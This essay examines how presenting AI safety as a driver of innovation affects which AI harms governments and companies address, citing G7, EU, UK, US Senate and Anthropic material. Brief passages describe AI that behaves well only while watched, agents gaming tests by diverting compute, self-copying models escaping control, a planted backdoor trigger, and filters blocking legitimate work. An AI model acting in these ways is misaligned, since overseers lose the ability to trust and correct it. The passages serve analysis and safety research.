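# Presenting AI safety as innovation: how it changes which AI harms get addressed

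## What it means to present AI safety as innovation

AI safety is the work of finding and reducing the harm that artificial intelligence systems can do, from a chatbot's bad medical advice to an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. The oldest reason governments and companies give for this work is that people should not get hurt. Another, common in official documents since about 2018, is that people will only adopt AI they trust, so a country that makes AI safer will also adopt it faster, innovate more and compete better. People who work on AI policy disagree about how this economic argument affects safety work. Some think it brings in money and political support that safety would never get otherwise. Others think it directs that money and support toward harms that customers notice and away from rarer, much larger ones. Still others doubt that the largest risks deserved so much attention in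 the first place.

### Two texts from the G7

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published in October 2023, asks developers of the most advanced AI to take eleven voluntary actions. The first is to test their systems for seven risks throughout development and use. The risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy; threats to democracy, such as disinformation; and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity.

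Twenty months later, on 17 June 2025, the G7 leaders (2025) issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. The word "safety" does not appear in it, and "safe" appears once, in the title of a 2024 plan about AI at work. The leaders promised to speed up the use of AI in public services and small firms, meet its energy needs and widen access to it in poorer countries. They raised concerns about strain on electricity grids, pressure on jobs, personal data and intellectual property, but did not mention AI-assisted weapons or models that copy themselves. They described the Hiroshima process as a way to "foster trust" so that small firms can reassure their customers and find new markets.

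The comparison is a little unfair, because one text is a code for developers and the other is a statement about the economy. The code also stayed in place, and the leaders promised to publicise the scheme under which companies report on how they follow it. The two texts are therefore good evidence that the G7's leaders changed the reasons they gave in public, but they are no evidence that any developer stopped testing for anything.

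### Framing

Social scientists call this sort of choice framing. Robert Entman's 1993 article *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* gives the classic account. It defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient (more noticeable and easier to remember) in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example was American news during the Cold War, which treated a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their aggression as the wrong, and US support for the other side as the remedy. Even if every fact in such a story were accurate, readers would be unlikely to consider other remedies, such as land reform.

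An innovation frame justifies reducing risk by its contribution to innovation, growth, adoption or competitiveness. In Entman's terms, the problem is that people and firms hesitate to use AI, the cause is distrust or legal uncertainty, the wrong is that everyone misses the benefits, and the remedies are measures that reassure people, such as standards, audits and clear rules. A security frame justifies the same work as protection against hostile states, criminals and attacks, and its natural remedies are secrecy, export controls and defence. Many measures fit both frames. Securing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, protects a company's trade secrets and keeps the model from a foreign army. Other measures fit only one frame, or neither. Environmental policy has had the same problem of fit since the UN's Brundtland report of 1987 tied the protection of nature to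 growth under the name "sustainable development".

### Three claims that sound alike

Officials who link safety to innovation may mean any of three things:

1. Safety does not hinder innovation.
2. Safety helps innovation.
3. Safety is worth doing because it helps innovation.

The first two claims are factual, and evidence can settle them one safety measure at a time. Someone who cares only about preventing deaths can accept or reject both without changing their mind about what to do. The last is a claim about why safety is worth pursuing, so it affects which measures are justified. If safety is worth pursuing because it helps innovation, then a measure that prevents a great deal of harm but does nothing for innovation loses its justification.

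One of the G7's worries is that AI models could copy themselves. Suppose a company spends a month checking whether its new model can copy itself onto outside computers. The check delays the launch, customers never hear about it, and if it finds nothing, it doesn't increase sales. In this case, the claim that safety does not hinder innovation is slightly false, and the claim that safety helps innovation is false, at least for this company and this year. This is close to decisive against the check for a government whose aim is innovation, but it doesn't matter to one whose aim is to keep AI under human control. By contrast, checking whether the company's customer-service bot invents refund rules is worth doing for either aim.

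The claim about reasons also comes in weaker and stronger forms. In the weaker form, a minister adds growth to a budget request as one more argument for a measure the ministry wants anyway, and little changes. In the stronger form, growth determines which requests go forward. Even then, it matters only if ranking safety measures by the harm they prevent gives a different order from ranking them by what they do for innovation. Most of the disagreement over the innovation frame is about how far the two rankings agree.

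### The kinds of harm

How far they agree depends on the harm. Six families cover most of what governments discuss.

Product failures that customers notice are the easiest to connect to sales. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of planned policy), has a box of hypothetical cases. In one, an AI assistant recommends a dangerous activity it found on a website, without understanding the context, and the user gets hurt. In another, which involves fraud and cyberattack, hackers with little technical skill use language models to run phishing campaigns that deliver malware. The white paper also has hypothetical cases of discrimination and privacy harms. A lender's software, trained on biased data, offers people different terms by race or gender. An applicant who gets a worse loan this way may never find out why. In the privacy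 case, household devices record enough conversation to build a near-complete portrait of a family's home life.

Harm to children is a separate family because politicians treat it as one. In a June 2023 speech, published by the Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, asked what would stop companies from using AI to track children's movements or damage their self-image and mental health. The G7's code, by contrast, mentions children only in a list of research priorities under its eighth action.

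An example of misuse for weapons is an AI system giving a terrorist group the expertise to make a biological agent that the group could not have made alone. Alignment risk is the chance that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its extreme form is loss of control, when people can no longer correct the system or shut it down. A model that copies itself out of its developers' reach would be a step toward this. Catastrophic risk, the chance of very large harm such as mass casualties, lies mainly in these last two families, though a bad enough cyberattack could also be catastrophic.

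### How the argument entered official texts

The European Union adopted the economic argument early. In 2018 the European Commission asked 52 experts to write ethical guidance. Their draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), calls for AI that respects fundamental rights and works reliably. It gives a legal reason, based on the EU's treaties and Charter, and a separate economic one: ethics would bring "responsible competitiveness" because users would trust the technology and adopt it more widely. By the time the Commission presented the final guidelines in April 2019, the economic reason had become more prominent. The news agency AgenSIR (2019) reported the official line that ethical AI was a "win-win proposition" and a possible competitive advantage for Europe. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the panel,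 argues in *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the story about trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets and used ethics as decoration.

The panel's cuts between the draft and the final version are more telling than its statements about trust. The draft had a short section on longer-term concerns, including that an AI able to build its own more powerful successors might lose the human values its designers had put in. The experts thought such events very unlikely but potentially very harmful, and admitted that they could not agree on them. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the section stayed, and that the panel reduced it to a footnote stating that many members found such scenarios unrealistic. It also reports that industry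 representatives, who made up half the panel if lobby associations are counted, successfully pushed to remove the "red lines", a list of things Europe should never do with AI, such as scoring citizens or researching autonomous weapons.

That account relies on members who lost the argument, especially Metzinger, and the head of the lobby group they blamed declined to comment. If it is right, loss of control was dropped from the guidelines because some scholars found it far-fetched, and the bans were dropped because companies disliked them. Only the second decision appears to have had a commercial motive. The bans would have protected people from surveillance and weapons, harms that nobody on the panel thought remote.

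The British white paper of March 2023 comes closer to making innovation the test. Ministers set three objectives: growth through easier innovation, public trust, and Britain's position as a global leader in AI. They wanted trust because distrust reduces demand for AI. They also argued that regulation can produce innovation, citing product safety law, which had led companies to develop safer goods. They concluded that a pro-innovation government must tolerate some risk and not step in every time. They put off legislation and left existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, as they saw fit. They assigned a central team to monitor "existential risks" from highly capable AI, along with other high-impact, low-probability risks.

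Before the end of the year, the same government had set up the AI Safety Institute, a state laboratory for testing advanced models, which a reader of the white paper would not have expected. In its response to the white paper's consultation, the UK government boasted that the institute was the world's first government-backed body of its kind.

The most explicit argument for AI safety as a means to innovation is in Schumer's June 2023 speech. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic ones) and explainability, the ability to find out why a system gave a particular answer. Schumer put innovation ahead of all four and called it "our north star", the same words the European experts had used for trustworthy AI. He argued that if the public thinks AI is unsafe, progress will slow or stop, so the country must seek safe innovation. By that reasoning, even a rare catastrophe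 matters, because it could end AI development.

The rest of the speech ties safety to innovation less closely. Schumer feared for elections, low-paid workers and humanity's ability to manage the technology at all, and did not present these as harms to innovation. Schumer also doubted that companies would add safeguards if their competitors did not have to, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety is good for business. Both can be true only if safety benefits the industry as a whole but is expensive for the firm that goes first, in which case an appeal to innovation is an argument for binding rules.

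Schumer then promised a series of expert forums, including one on "doomsday scenarios" and another partly on alignment. Senators held nine that autumn with more than 150 experts. One was titled "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", and no title mentioned alignment. After the forums, Schumer and three colleagues in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2024. They asked Congress to raise spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year. They attached no such figure to their requests on risk, which were weaker for larger and less familiar harms. They wanted committees to "develop legislation" on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but only to explore ways to deter fraud against the elderly and veterans. On artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks, committees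 were first to agree on a definition, then estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and base policy on the answer. The senators also wanted any rules about risk to leave room for continued innovation. The privacy professionals' association IAPP found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document.

Yet the senators also asked for money for the US AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of the British laboratory, and put the request in the chapter on supporting innovation. They put money to assess AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats under defence. So the innovation heading did not keep work on severe dangers out of the roadmap, and it gave the institute a place there. The roadmap was only a request from four senators, however, and did not itself appropriate any money.

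In the same month, ten countries and the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, was called the AI Safety Summit. In Seoul the signatories called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", without making any of them the reason for the others. Although the title now included innovation as well as safety, they still backed the creation and expansion of safety institutes, which work on catastrophic risk, and promised to cooperate on safety research. Two of those institutes, the British and the American, changed their names in 2025.

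### What would count as an answer

The question is which harms get more attention and which get less when governments justify AI safety by its benefits to innovation, and in particular whether catastrophic and alignment risks get less attention than harms that are easier to justify this way. Official language is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is also the weakest, because what governments do can differ from what they write. Britain wrote about tolerating risk but then built a laboratory to study it, and the G7 stopped writing about weapons in 2025 but kept a code that covers them.

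Better evidence would be a change in what governments and companies do. A government might tell its testing institute to take up fraud and drop loss of control, or move money from one team to another. Researchers might leave a subject because the grants have gone elsewhere. A parliament might pass a law that imposes duties on chatbots for children but none on models that could help make a pathogen. These changes can happen independently. For example, an institute can lose half its staff while its mandate stays the same.

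Such a change could have other causes, since policy also shifts after elections, under pressure from rivals abroad, or because officials decide that a danger is smaller than they had thought, as some of the European experts did in 2019. Displacement, in the strict sense, means that one harm loses attention, money or legal protection because another gains them, so a gain for one harm is not enough to show it. A researcher also has to find something the losing harm already had, or was about to get, and trace where it went.

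## The case that safety and innovation support each other

People who think safety and innovation support each other expect little displacement, because a measure that makes AI both safer and more useful doesn't force anyone to choose. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, argue this for poorer countries. They object to the idea that such countries must adopt AI first and deal with the risks later, which they think international summits have encouraged. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park focused on the dangers of the most advanced models, but the 2025 summit in Paris celebrated investment, and one in Kigali the same year stressed AI's potential for development. They call safety and security "the conditions for sustainable innovation", and count catastrophic misuse, bias and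 disruption to jobs all as safety problems.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a similar claim about the countries competing to lead in AI. Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race "Regulation Sacrifice." The belief only makes sense if oversight slows innovation a great deal, and Abiri argues that well-designed oversight often speeds it up. Environmental economists call a version of this claim the Porter hypothesis. Safety and innovation would then be complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, for example, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and many small banks stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

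### Trust and adoption

Few people can check how an AI system works, so they use it if they believe it will help them and won't hurt them. Safety measures give them reason to believe this. More people then use AI, companies earn and invest more, and the economy grows. Wiaterek and colleagues give the example of M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending and storing money by mobile phone. Users had to trust a new system with their cash, and institutional backing and strong security reassured them. Widespread use of the service transformed Kenya's economy.

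Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, gave an American version of the argument. At the time, 5% of US businesses used AI, and only 39% of Americans would trust it at work. Wilson compared AI to food and air travel, which people buy because they expect someone to have tested them. A good set of tests before a model's release would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million that Google spent on training Gemini. Even if the tests cost several times more, they would add little to a company's expenses.

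M-PESA is good evidence about harms that customers suffer and notice, because users who lose money tell their neighbours. The same reasoning applies to chatbots that give wrong answers, fraud against users, and harm to children whose parents choose the product. It applies poorly to discrimination, because companies that make biased loan software sell it to lenders, not to the applicants it harms. It applies even less well to weapons and loss of control. The victims of an AI-designed pathogen may never have used AI, and ordinary users can't tell from their own conversations whether a model could help design one.

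The comparison with air travel suggests an answer. Passengers can't see metal fatigue, but they trust the inspectors who look for it, so a respected examiner could make customers care about safety they can't see. However, planes with hidden faults eventually crash, and the public then learns which inspectors are good. An AI examiner who never checked whether models would help with pathogens could reassure customers as well as one who did, perhaps for many years. Wilson's proposal has a related problem. Its tests look for dangers such as help with building a bomb, and Wilson accepts that biased hiring and medical mistakes may need other measures later, but those are the failures office workers and patients have most reason to worry about.

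Wiaterek and colleagues also note that public trust in AI is already high in poorer countries because people there see its benefits. If so, distrust is probably not holding back adoption there, though safety measures could still keep trust from collapsing after a scandal.

### Clear rules and investment

An investor considering an AI company can't be sure whether a law will ban its product next year, or who will pay if the product injures someone. The investor may wait or ask for a higher return. Clear rules remove some of this doubt, which makes it easier for companies to raise money and plan ahead.

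Abiri's evidence comes mostly from other industries. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority pioneered the "sandbox", in which firms try out new financial products under supervision. Firms that took part raised 15% more money and were 50% more likely to raise capital at all. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after reforms that began in 1992, while the number of approvals rose. Abiri credits fixed deadlines, clear standards of evidence and adequate funding.

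The evidence most directly about AI comes from China. Regulators there held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE, for roughly six months while they finished a compulsory security assessment. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks.

These cases show that regulators can make oversight faster and more predictable, but not that oversight attracts investment in AI. Abiri cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main thing that would make a market grow, but they were asked about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

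Investors also care more about knowing the rules than about having strict ones. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Abiri's article treats the ban as the extreme case of the thinking it opposes, yet the ban would have given companies considerable certainty. The argument from certainty is therefore most useful for harms that already bring lawsuits or seem likely to bring regulation, such as medical errors, privacy breaches and discrimination, where companies may prefer a settled rule to an open-ended risk. The argument gives no reason to create a duty to test for weapons misuse in a country where nobody expects one, because proposing the duty would create uncertainty.

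Abiri wants governments to guard against bioweapons and AI that nobody controls, but defends this on grounds of security, not innovation. Later in the article, Abiri argues that deregulation makes every country less secure, because rivals catch up with a technical lead within months and the dangerous capabilities spread to everyone. Someone who accepted only the article's claims about innovation would have much less reason to worry about bioweapons.

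### Accidents and backlash

If an AI system causes a disaster, voters may blame the whole industry, and politicians may then restrict careful companies along with the careless one. Anyone who wants AI to progress therefore has a reason to prevent disasters, including ones other people's products might cause. Schumer relied on this argument in 2023. It covers more harms than the argument about trust, because the victims don't have to be customers. It applies to cyberattacks, AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, provided that people would blame AI for them.

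Wiaterek and colleagues give two examples of the harm that neglecting safety can cause. One is the Philippines' Bataan nuclear plant, which cost over $2 billion and never operated. They use it to illustrate the danger of importing technology without enough attention to local risks, such as a shortage of engineers or a vulnerable environment. They contrast it with the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which builds safety standards into wider programmes of training and infrastructure. The other is the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, in which criminals disabled government computer systems and demanded payment. It targeted more than 20 government agencies, led the country to declare a national emergency and cost about 2.4% of its annual GDP. Wiaterek and colleagues expect AI to make such attacks more frequent and severe.

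Bataan is also partly a case of backlash, though Wiaterek and colleagues don't present it as one. The Philippine government halted construction for a safety review after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, and a new government decided not to run the plant in 1986, just after the Chernobyl disaster. Accidents abroad thus helped to stop the plant, which had never had an accident itself. Wiaterek and colleagues don't report that anyone in Costa Rica turned against computers, so that case supports a simpler argument, that safety failures are expensive for the country where they happen. This may be the better argument for a government, because a finance minister has to deal with the loss of 2.4% of GDP whoever suffers it, while a software company can ignore damage to people who aren't its customers. A minister who wants growth thus has a reason to care about some harms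 that a company would treat as externalities (costs that fall on outsiders).

The argument about backlash has two weaknesses. One is Schumer's own worry that companies won't add safeguards if their competitors don't have to. The other is that a backlash can stop AI only once. A catastrophe that killed ten thousand people and one that killed ten million might both end AI development, and a government that cared only about innovation would then have no more reason to prevent the larger one. In practice ministers care about deaths too, but that is a separate reason for safety from protecting innovation.

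### Safety research and better products

Much safety research aims to make models do what people intend, and customers will pay for that. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), a profile in *Fortune* magazine, describes how this worked for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Kahn that they soon found "synergies" between safety work and what businesses wanted. For example, a bank wants its chatbot to follow human intentions, which is also the aim of alignment research. An executive at Salesforce, a business software company, told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they thought its model more secure.

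It is hard to know how much of Anthropic's success comes from safety. Kahn also reports that Claude won business customers largely because it did their work better, especially programming. The design company Figma chose Claude for a new product because of the quality of the code it writes.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want to spread the benefits of such research beyond the company that pays for it. They propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model (one of the most advanced) to publish a small "analog" of it within three months. The company would train the analog on the same data, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (roughly, weights). They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost less than $100,000. Outside researchers could study it, find ways to make it safer, and transfer these to the large model.

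The proposal depends on whether such transfers work. It cites one experiment in which researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, so that a certain input made it misbehave. They found an adjustment to the model's internal activity that blocked this, and converted it for use in models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. In those models, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. This is encouraging, but the larger of these models was only six times the size of the first, whereas under the proposal a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog.

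Research of this kind addresses alignment risk, which the trust argument mostly leaves out. But customers only pay for alignment they can see. Until it gets a chance to misbehave, a model that follows instructions only while people are watching will answer a bank's customers as well as one that follows them because its training worked, so the company has no commercial reason to find out which one it has.

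Safeguards against misuse can annoy customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for cyber misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic told customers that its new models would interrupt them 85% less often on medical or biology questions. Anthropic's filters may have become more accurate, in which case nobody lost any protection. But customers complain about false alarms, while people who could be harmed by a request the filter should have blocked don't know they have a reason to complain.

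### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes to make the whole industry safer through competition. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values. The idea is that if one company shows it can be both safe and successful, others will have to compete on safety too. Anthropic calls safety a collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees".

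Market pressure works on faults that customers see. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay critical of the strategy, gives the example of a chief executive who promised on a Sunday to fix a model's problems, some of them that day. Anthropic also hoped that rival companies would copy its policies and that laws might follow, which could work even for harms that customers never see.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and reviewed the policy's results (Anthropic, 2026). Under the original 2023 version, the company was supposed to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help make dangerous weapons. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Some companies also introduced filters against bioweapon requests,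 and California, New York and the EU began to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

The best evidence that a race to the top can address the largest risks is Anthropic's own account of its influence, in which the main steps were other companies adopting similar policies and legislators drawing on them. Those companies may have had their own reasons. The account also gives little support to the idea that the market rewards safety, because neither step depended on customers.

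Anthropic acknowledged what hadn't worked. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that wasn't enough to show whether they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. US politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. No company could put the highest safeguards in place alone, and the research organisation RAND had judged that the top level of security against the theft of model weights was not yet possible. Anthropic therefore separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry, and turned many of its plans into public goals instead of firm commitments.

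The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) presented Anthropic's loosening of a commitment on catastrophic risk as a conflict between the company's early ideals and the pressure to make money. About a week later, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had risen to the top of Apple's download charts after it stood up to the Pentagon. Users were flocking to the company within days of the change to its commitment. This was a single episode, and the publicity alone may have brought many of the downloads, but it is what one would expect if trust depends on what people can see.

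The strategy also requires Anthropic to stay near the front, since companies have little reason to copy a rival that is falling behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-offering documents, concludes that Anthropic won't slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry does. Critics think this makes the company part of the danger. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to be first to build AI that improves itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control.

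### Getting ministers and companies to agree

Supporters of the innovation frame also have a political argument, which could hold even if some of the economic ones fail. They can argue that the frame wins support for safety work from people who wouldn't act on warnings. A minister who doesn't believe humans could lose control of AI may still fund a testing laboratory in the hope of growth, and its scientists can then look for other dangers too. Four US senators gave ministers elsewhere an example to follow when they put their request for the US AI Safety Institute in a chapter on innovation.

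Upadhyay and colleagues blame the objection that safety hurts innovation for the defeat of several measures, including SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models, and President Biden's executive order on AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also blames some of the people who warned about AI's risks. He writes that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He considers the backlash inevitable and says that by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions.

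In October 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) presented Anthropic as a contributor to national leadership in AI. In it, Amodei strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance on the need to maximise uses of AI that help people, such as medical breakthroughs. That autumn, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was accusing Anthropic of exaggerating threats to win rules that it was best placed to meet.

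The new language doesn't seem to have ended the hostility. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a year later Anthropic told investors its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This is weak evidence, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in IPO filings, but it hardly suggests that talk of American leadership had solved the problem. Ministers also sometimes act on warnings. Britain founded an institute in 2023, when worry about AI was near its peak, and named it the AI Safety Institute.

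### Turning ordinary institutions to extreme harms

Supporters can accept that most of these arguments work best for harms that people notice, and reply that a government can build institutions for ordinary harms and later use them for extreme ones. An office that investigates faulty chatbots needs engineers who can test models, a legal right to see company documents, and a system for reporting incidents. All of these would also help with more dangerous models.

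Building safety capacity early matters if politics is slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A government that slow has to start hiring engineers before a danger is obvious. Anthropic has proposed a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that scale up as the risk increases. Wiaterek and colleagues want poorer countries to build safety capacity around local needs, but also wanted the 2026 summit in India to renew attention to the risks of advanced AI.

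Some abilities would transfer better than others. Anthropic's trouble with biological testing suggests that even a company with specialist staff struggles to tell how dangerous its own models are. An office with experts on refunds and biased loans would have to hire different people and, in many cases, get access to secret information about weapons. It might also need new legal powers, because a consumer regulator usually deals with products on sale, whereas loss of control could begin with a model that a company uses only internally.

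The reply is strongest when a government plans for the change from the start, for example by giving the office access to unreleased models before the office needs them. A broad mandate helps because officials can take up new dangers without a new law from parliament. The same mandate also lets a later minister move staff from extreme harms to ordinary ones just as easily.

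## The case that the innovation frame leaves out the largest risks

Critics of the innovation frame start with how a company chooses safety measures when it can't afford them all and must justify each one by its return. The company will rank the measures by private return, the part of the benefit that goes to whoever pays, and buy from the top of the list until the money runs out.

Private returns on safety work tend to be low when the victims aren't customers, when the harm is rare, delayed or unprecedented, and when the remedy is to slow down or not build something. Catastrophic and alignment risks have all of these features. The selection argument is that if safety work has to be profitable, money will therefore go toward preventing other harms, even if everyone involved sincerely worries about catastrophes.

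### Why the largest risks earn little

AI can harm people who aren't the developer's customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of scientists, gives the example of AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer doesn't pay for. Companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. The harm from a pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help could be all three, and investigators might never establish whether an AI model had contributed, or which one.

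Companies have even less incentive to prevent rare disasters. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so a disaster that would bankrupt it ten times over is no worse for its shareholders than one that would bankrupt it once. A chief executive who skips a precaution against a one-in-a-thousand disaster will also look right 999 times out of 1,000. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), competing AI companies mostly seem to take a "we'll deal with it when we get there" approach to catastrophic risks. The paper proposes requiring them to insure against these risks, so that insurers would enforce minimum precautions. Companies would pay something for the danger every year through their premiums, instead of only after a disaster.

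Schumer's worry about less careful competitors matters most when the remedy is delay, because a company that holds back a release for more testing may lose market share, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how, as a result, developers capture the gains from releasing and enlarging models but don't account for the cost of catastrophic risk when making those decisions.

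*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that rents its language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot cuts the agencies' costs, but it sometimes gives customers unqualified legal advice, which damages the agencies' reputations. The developer and the agencies can each pay for extra safety training. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would be most profitable for the industry as a whole, which supports the argument from trust. But the developer may spend too little, because its training makes the model safer for every agency and the fees it can negotiate recover only part of that benefit.

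Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The developer in the model may underinvest even in preventing mistakes that paying customers notice and complain about, which should make critics of the frame more worried.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models alignment risk directly. In the model, companies give computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it from the work their owners want to another task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity agents divert across the whole economy, the higher the probability *q* of a common loss that leaves everyone with only a fraction *ρ* of their income. On average, people keep 1 − *q* + *ρq* of what they would otherwise have earned. With a 10% chance of losing half of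 everyone's income, for example, they keep 95% on average.

Each investor takes *q* as given, because no single company's capacity changes it noticeably. Since all investors reason this way, they can together build more AI capacity than is good for people. A small coordinated cut in capacity would then leave people better off, and a small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to checking what the agents do can also leave them better off.

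Markets also provide some protection in the model. When agents divert capacity, companies want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful work then becomes more profitable, which gives agents that put some value on profit a reason to return to it. In a version with two industries, Pinter constructs a case where investors build too little AI capacity. He also asked leading AI models for plausible values to use in the model, and their central estimates implied little diversion and little added danger from the common loss, for now. So the model explains how a market could neglect a shared danger, but gives no strong reason to think the danger is already large.

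### A worked example

Here is a made-up example of how much the choice of ranking can matter. A company has 20 to spend on safety and four measures to choose from, each costing 10. The benefit to society includes any benefit to the company.

| Measure | Benefit to society | Private return |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors for paying customers | 20 | 15 |
| Fraud prevention | 30 | 14 |
| Bias testing in hiring tools | 25 | 6 |
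| Loss-of-control research | 60 | 2 |

The figure of 60 for loss-of-control research assumes that the research would cut the chance of a 60,000 loss by one in a thousand. The company's share is only 2 because the company is worth 2,000 and can't lose more than that.

If the company ranks the measures by private return, it buys error reduction and fraud prevention. It spends 20 and gets back 29, and society gains 50. If it ranked them by benefit to society, it would buy loss-of-control research and fraud prevention, and society would gain 90.

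A larger budget wouldn't change the company's choice. Bias testing costs 10 and returns 6, so a company that wanted its money back would refuse it even with cash to spare. Biased hiring is neither rare nor unprecedented, but the company rejects testing for it because, as with biased loan software, the people protected don't buy the product. The ranking therefore excludes any measure that no one will pay for, whether or not the harm is catastrophic. Even without loss-of-control research on the list, society would lose from the company's choice, though much less, because it would gain 50 instead of the 55 that fraud prevention and bias testing would have brought.

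Suppose that a government pays for one measure on grounds of national security. If it chooses loss-of-control research, the company still buys error reduction and fraud prevention, and society gains 110 from a total outlay of 30. The best possible use of 30 would bring 115. But the government might choose fraud prevention, since criminals are a security problem too. The company would then buy only error reduction, because neither of the other measures returns its cost, and society would gain 50, the same as when the government paid nothing. In this example, public money helps only if it goes to something the company wouldn't have bought anyway.

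In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the American AI safety institute to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Companies already pay for some cybersecurity, but few customers will pay extra for a model that refuses to help with nerve gas. Loss of control wasn't among Lutnick's examples, and it is hard to demonstrate a harm that has never happened. Presenting AI safety as security also works best when there is an enemy, and there may be none behind a model that escapes its developers' control.

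The example depends heavily on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which nobody could check in a real case. If the research cut the chance of disaster by less than one in 2,400, it would be worth less to society than bias testing, and the two rankings would differ by only 5.

### Smaller harms and a problem for the argument

Some real harms are in the same position as bias testing in the example. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) studied the neglect of addiction to chatbots and of deskilling, when people lose an ability because AI does the work for them. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to cognitive and mental health. Two of those ten dealt with addiction, and none dealt with deskilling. One remedy they propose is to encourage people to use chatbots less, which a company that sells chatbots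 has no economic reason to do.

They suggest several causes besides commercial interest, such as legal obligations, the difficulty of identifying some harms, and industry's influence over academic research. They acknowledge that the list is based largely on their own perception.

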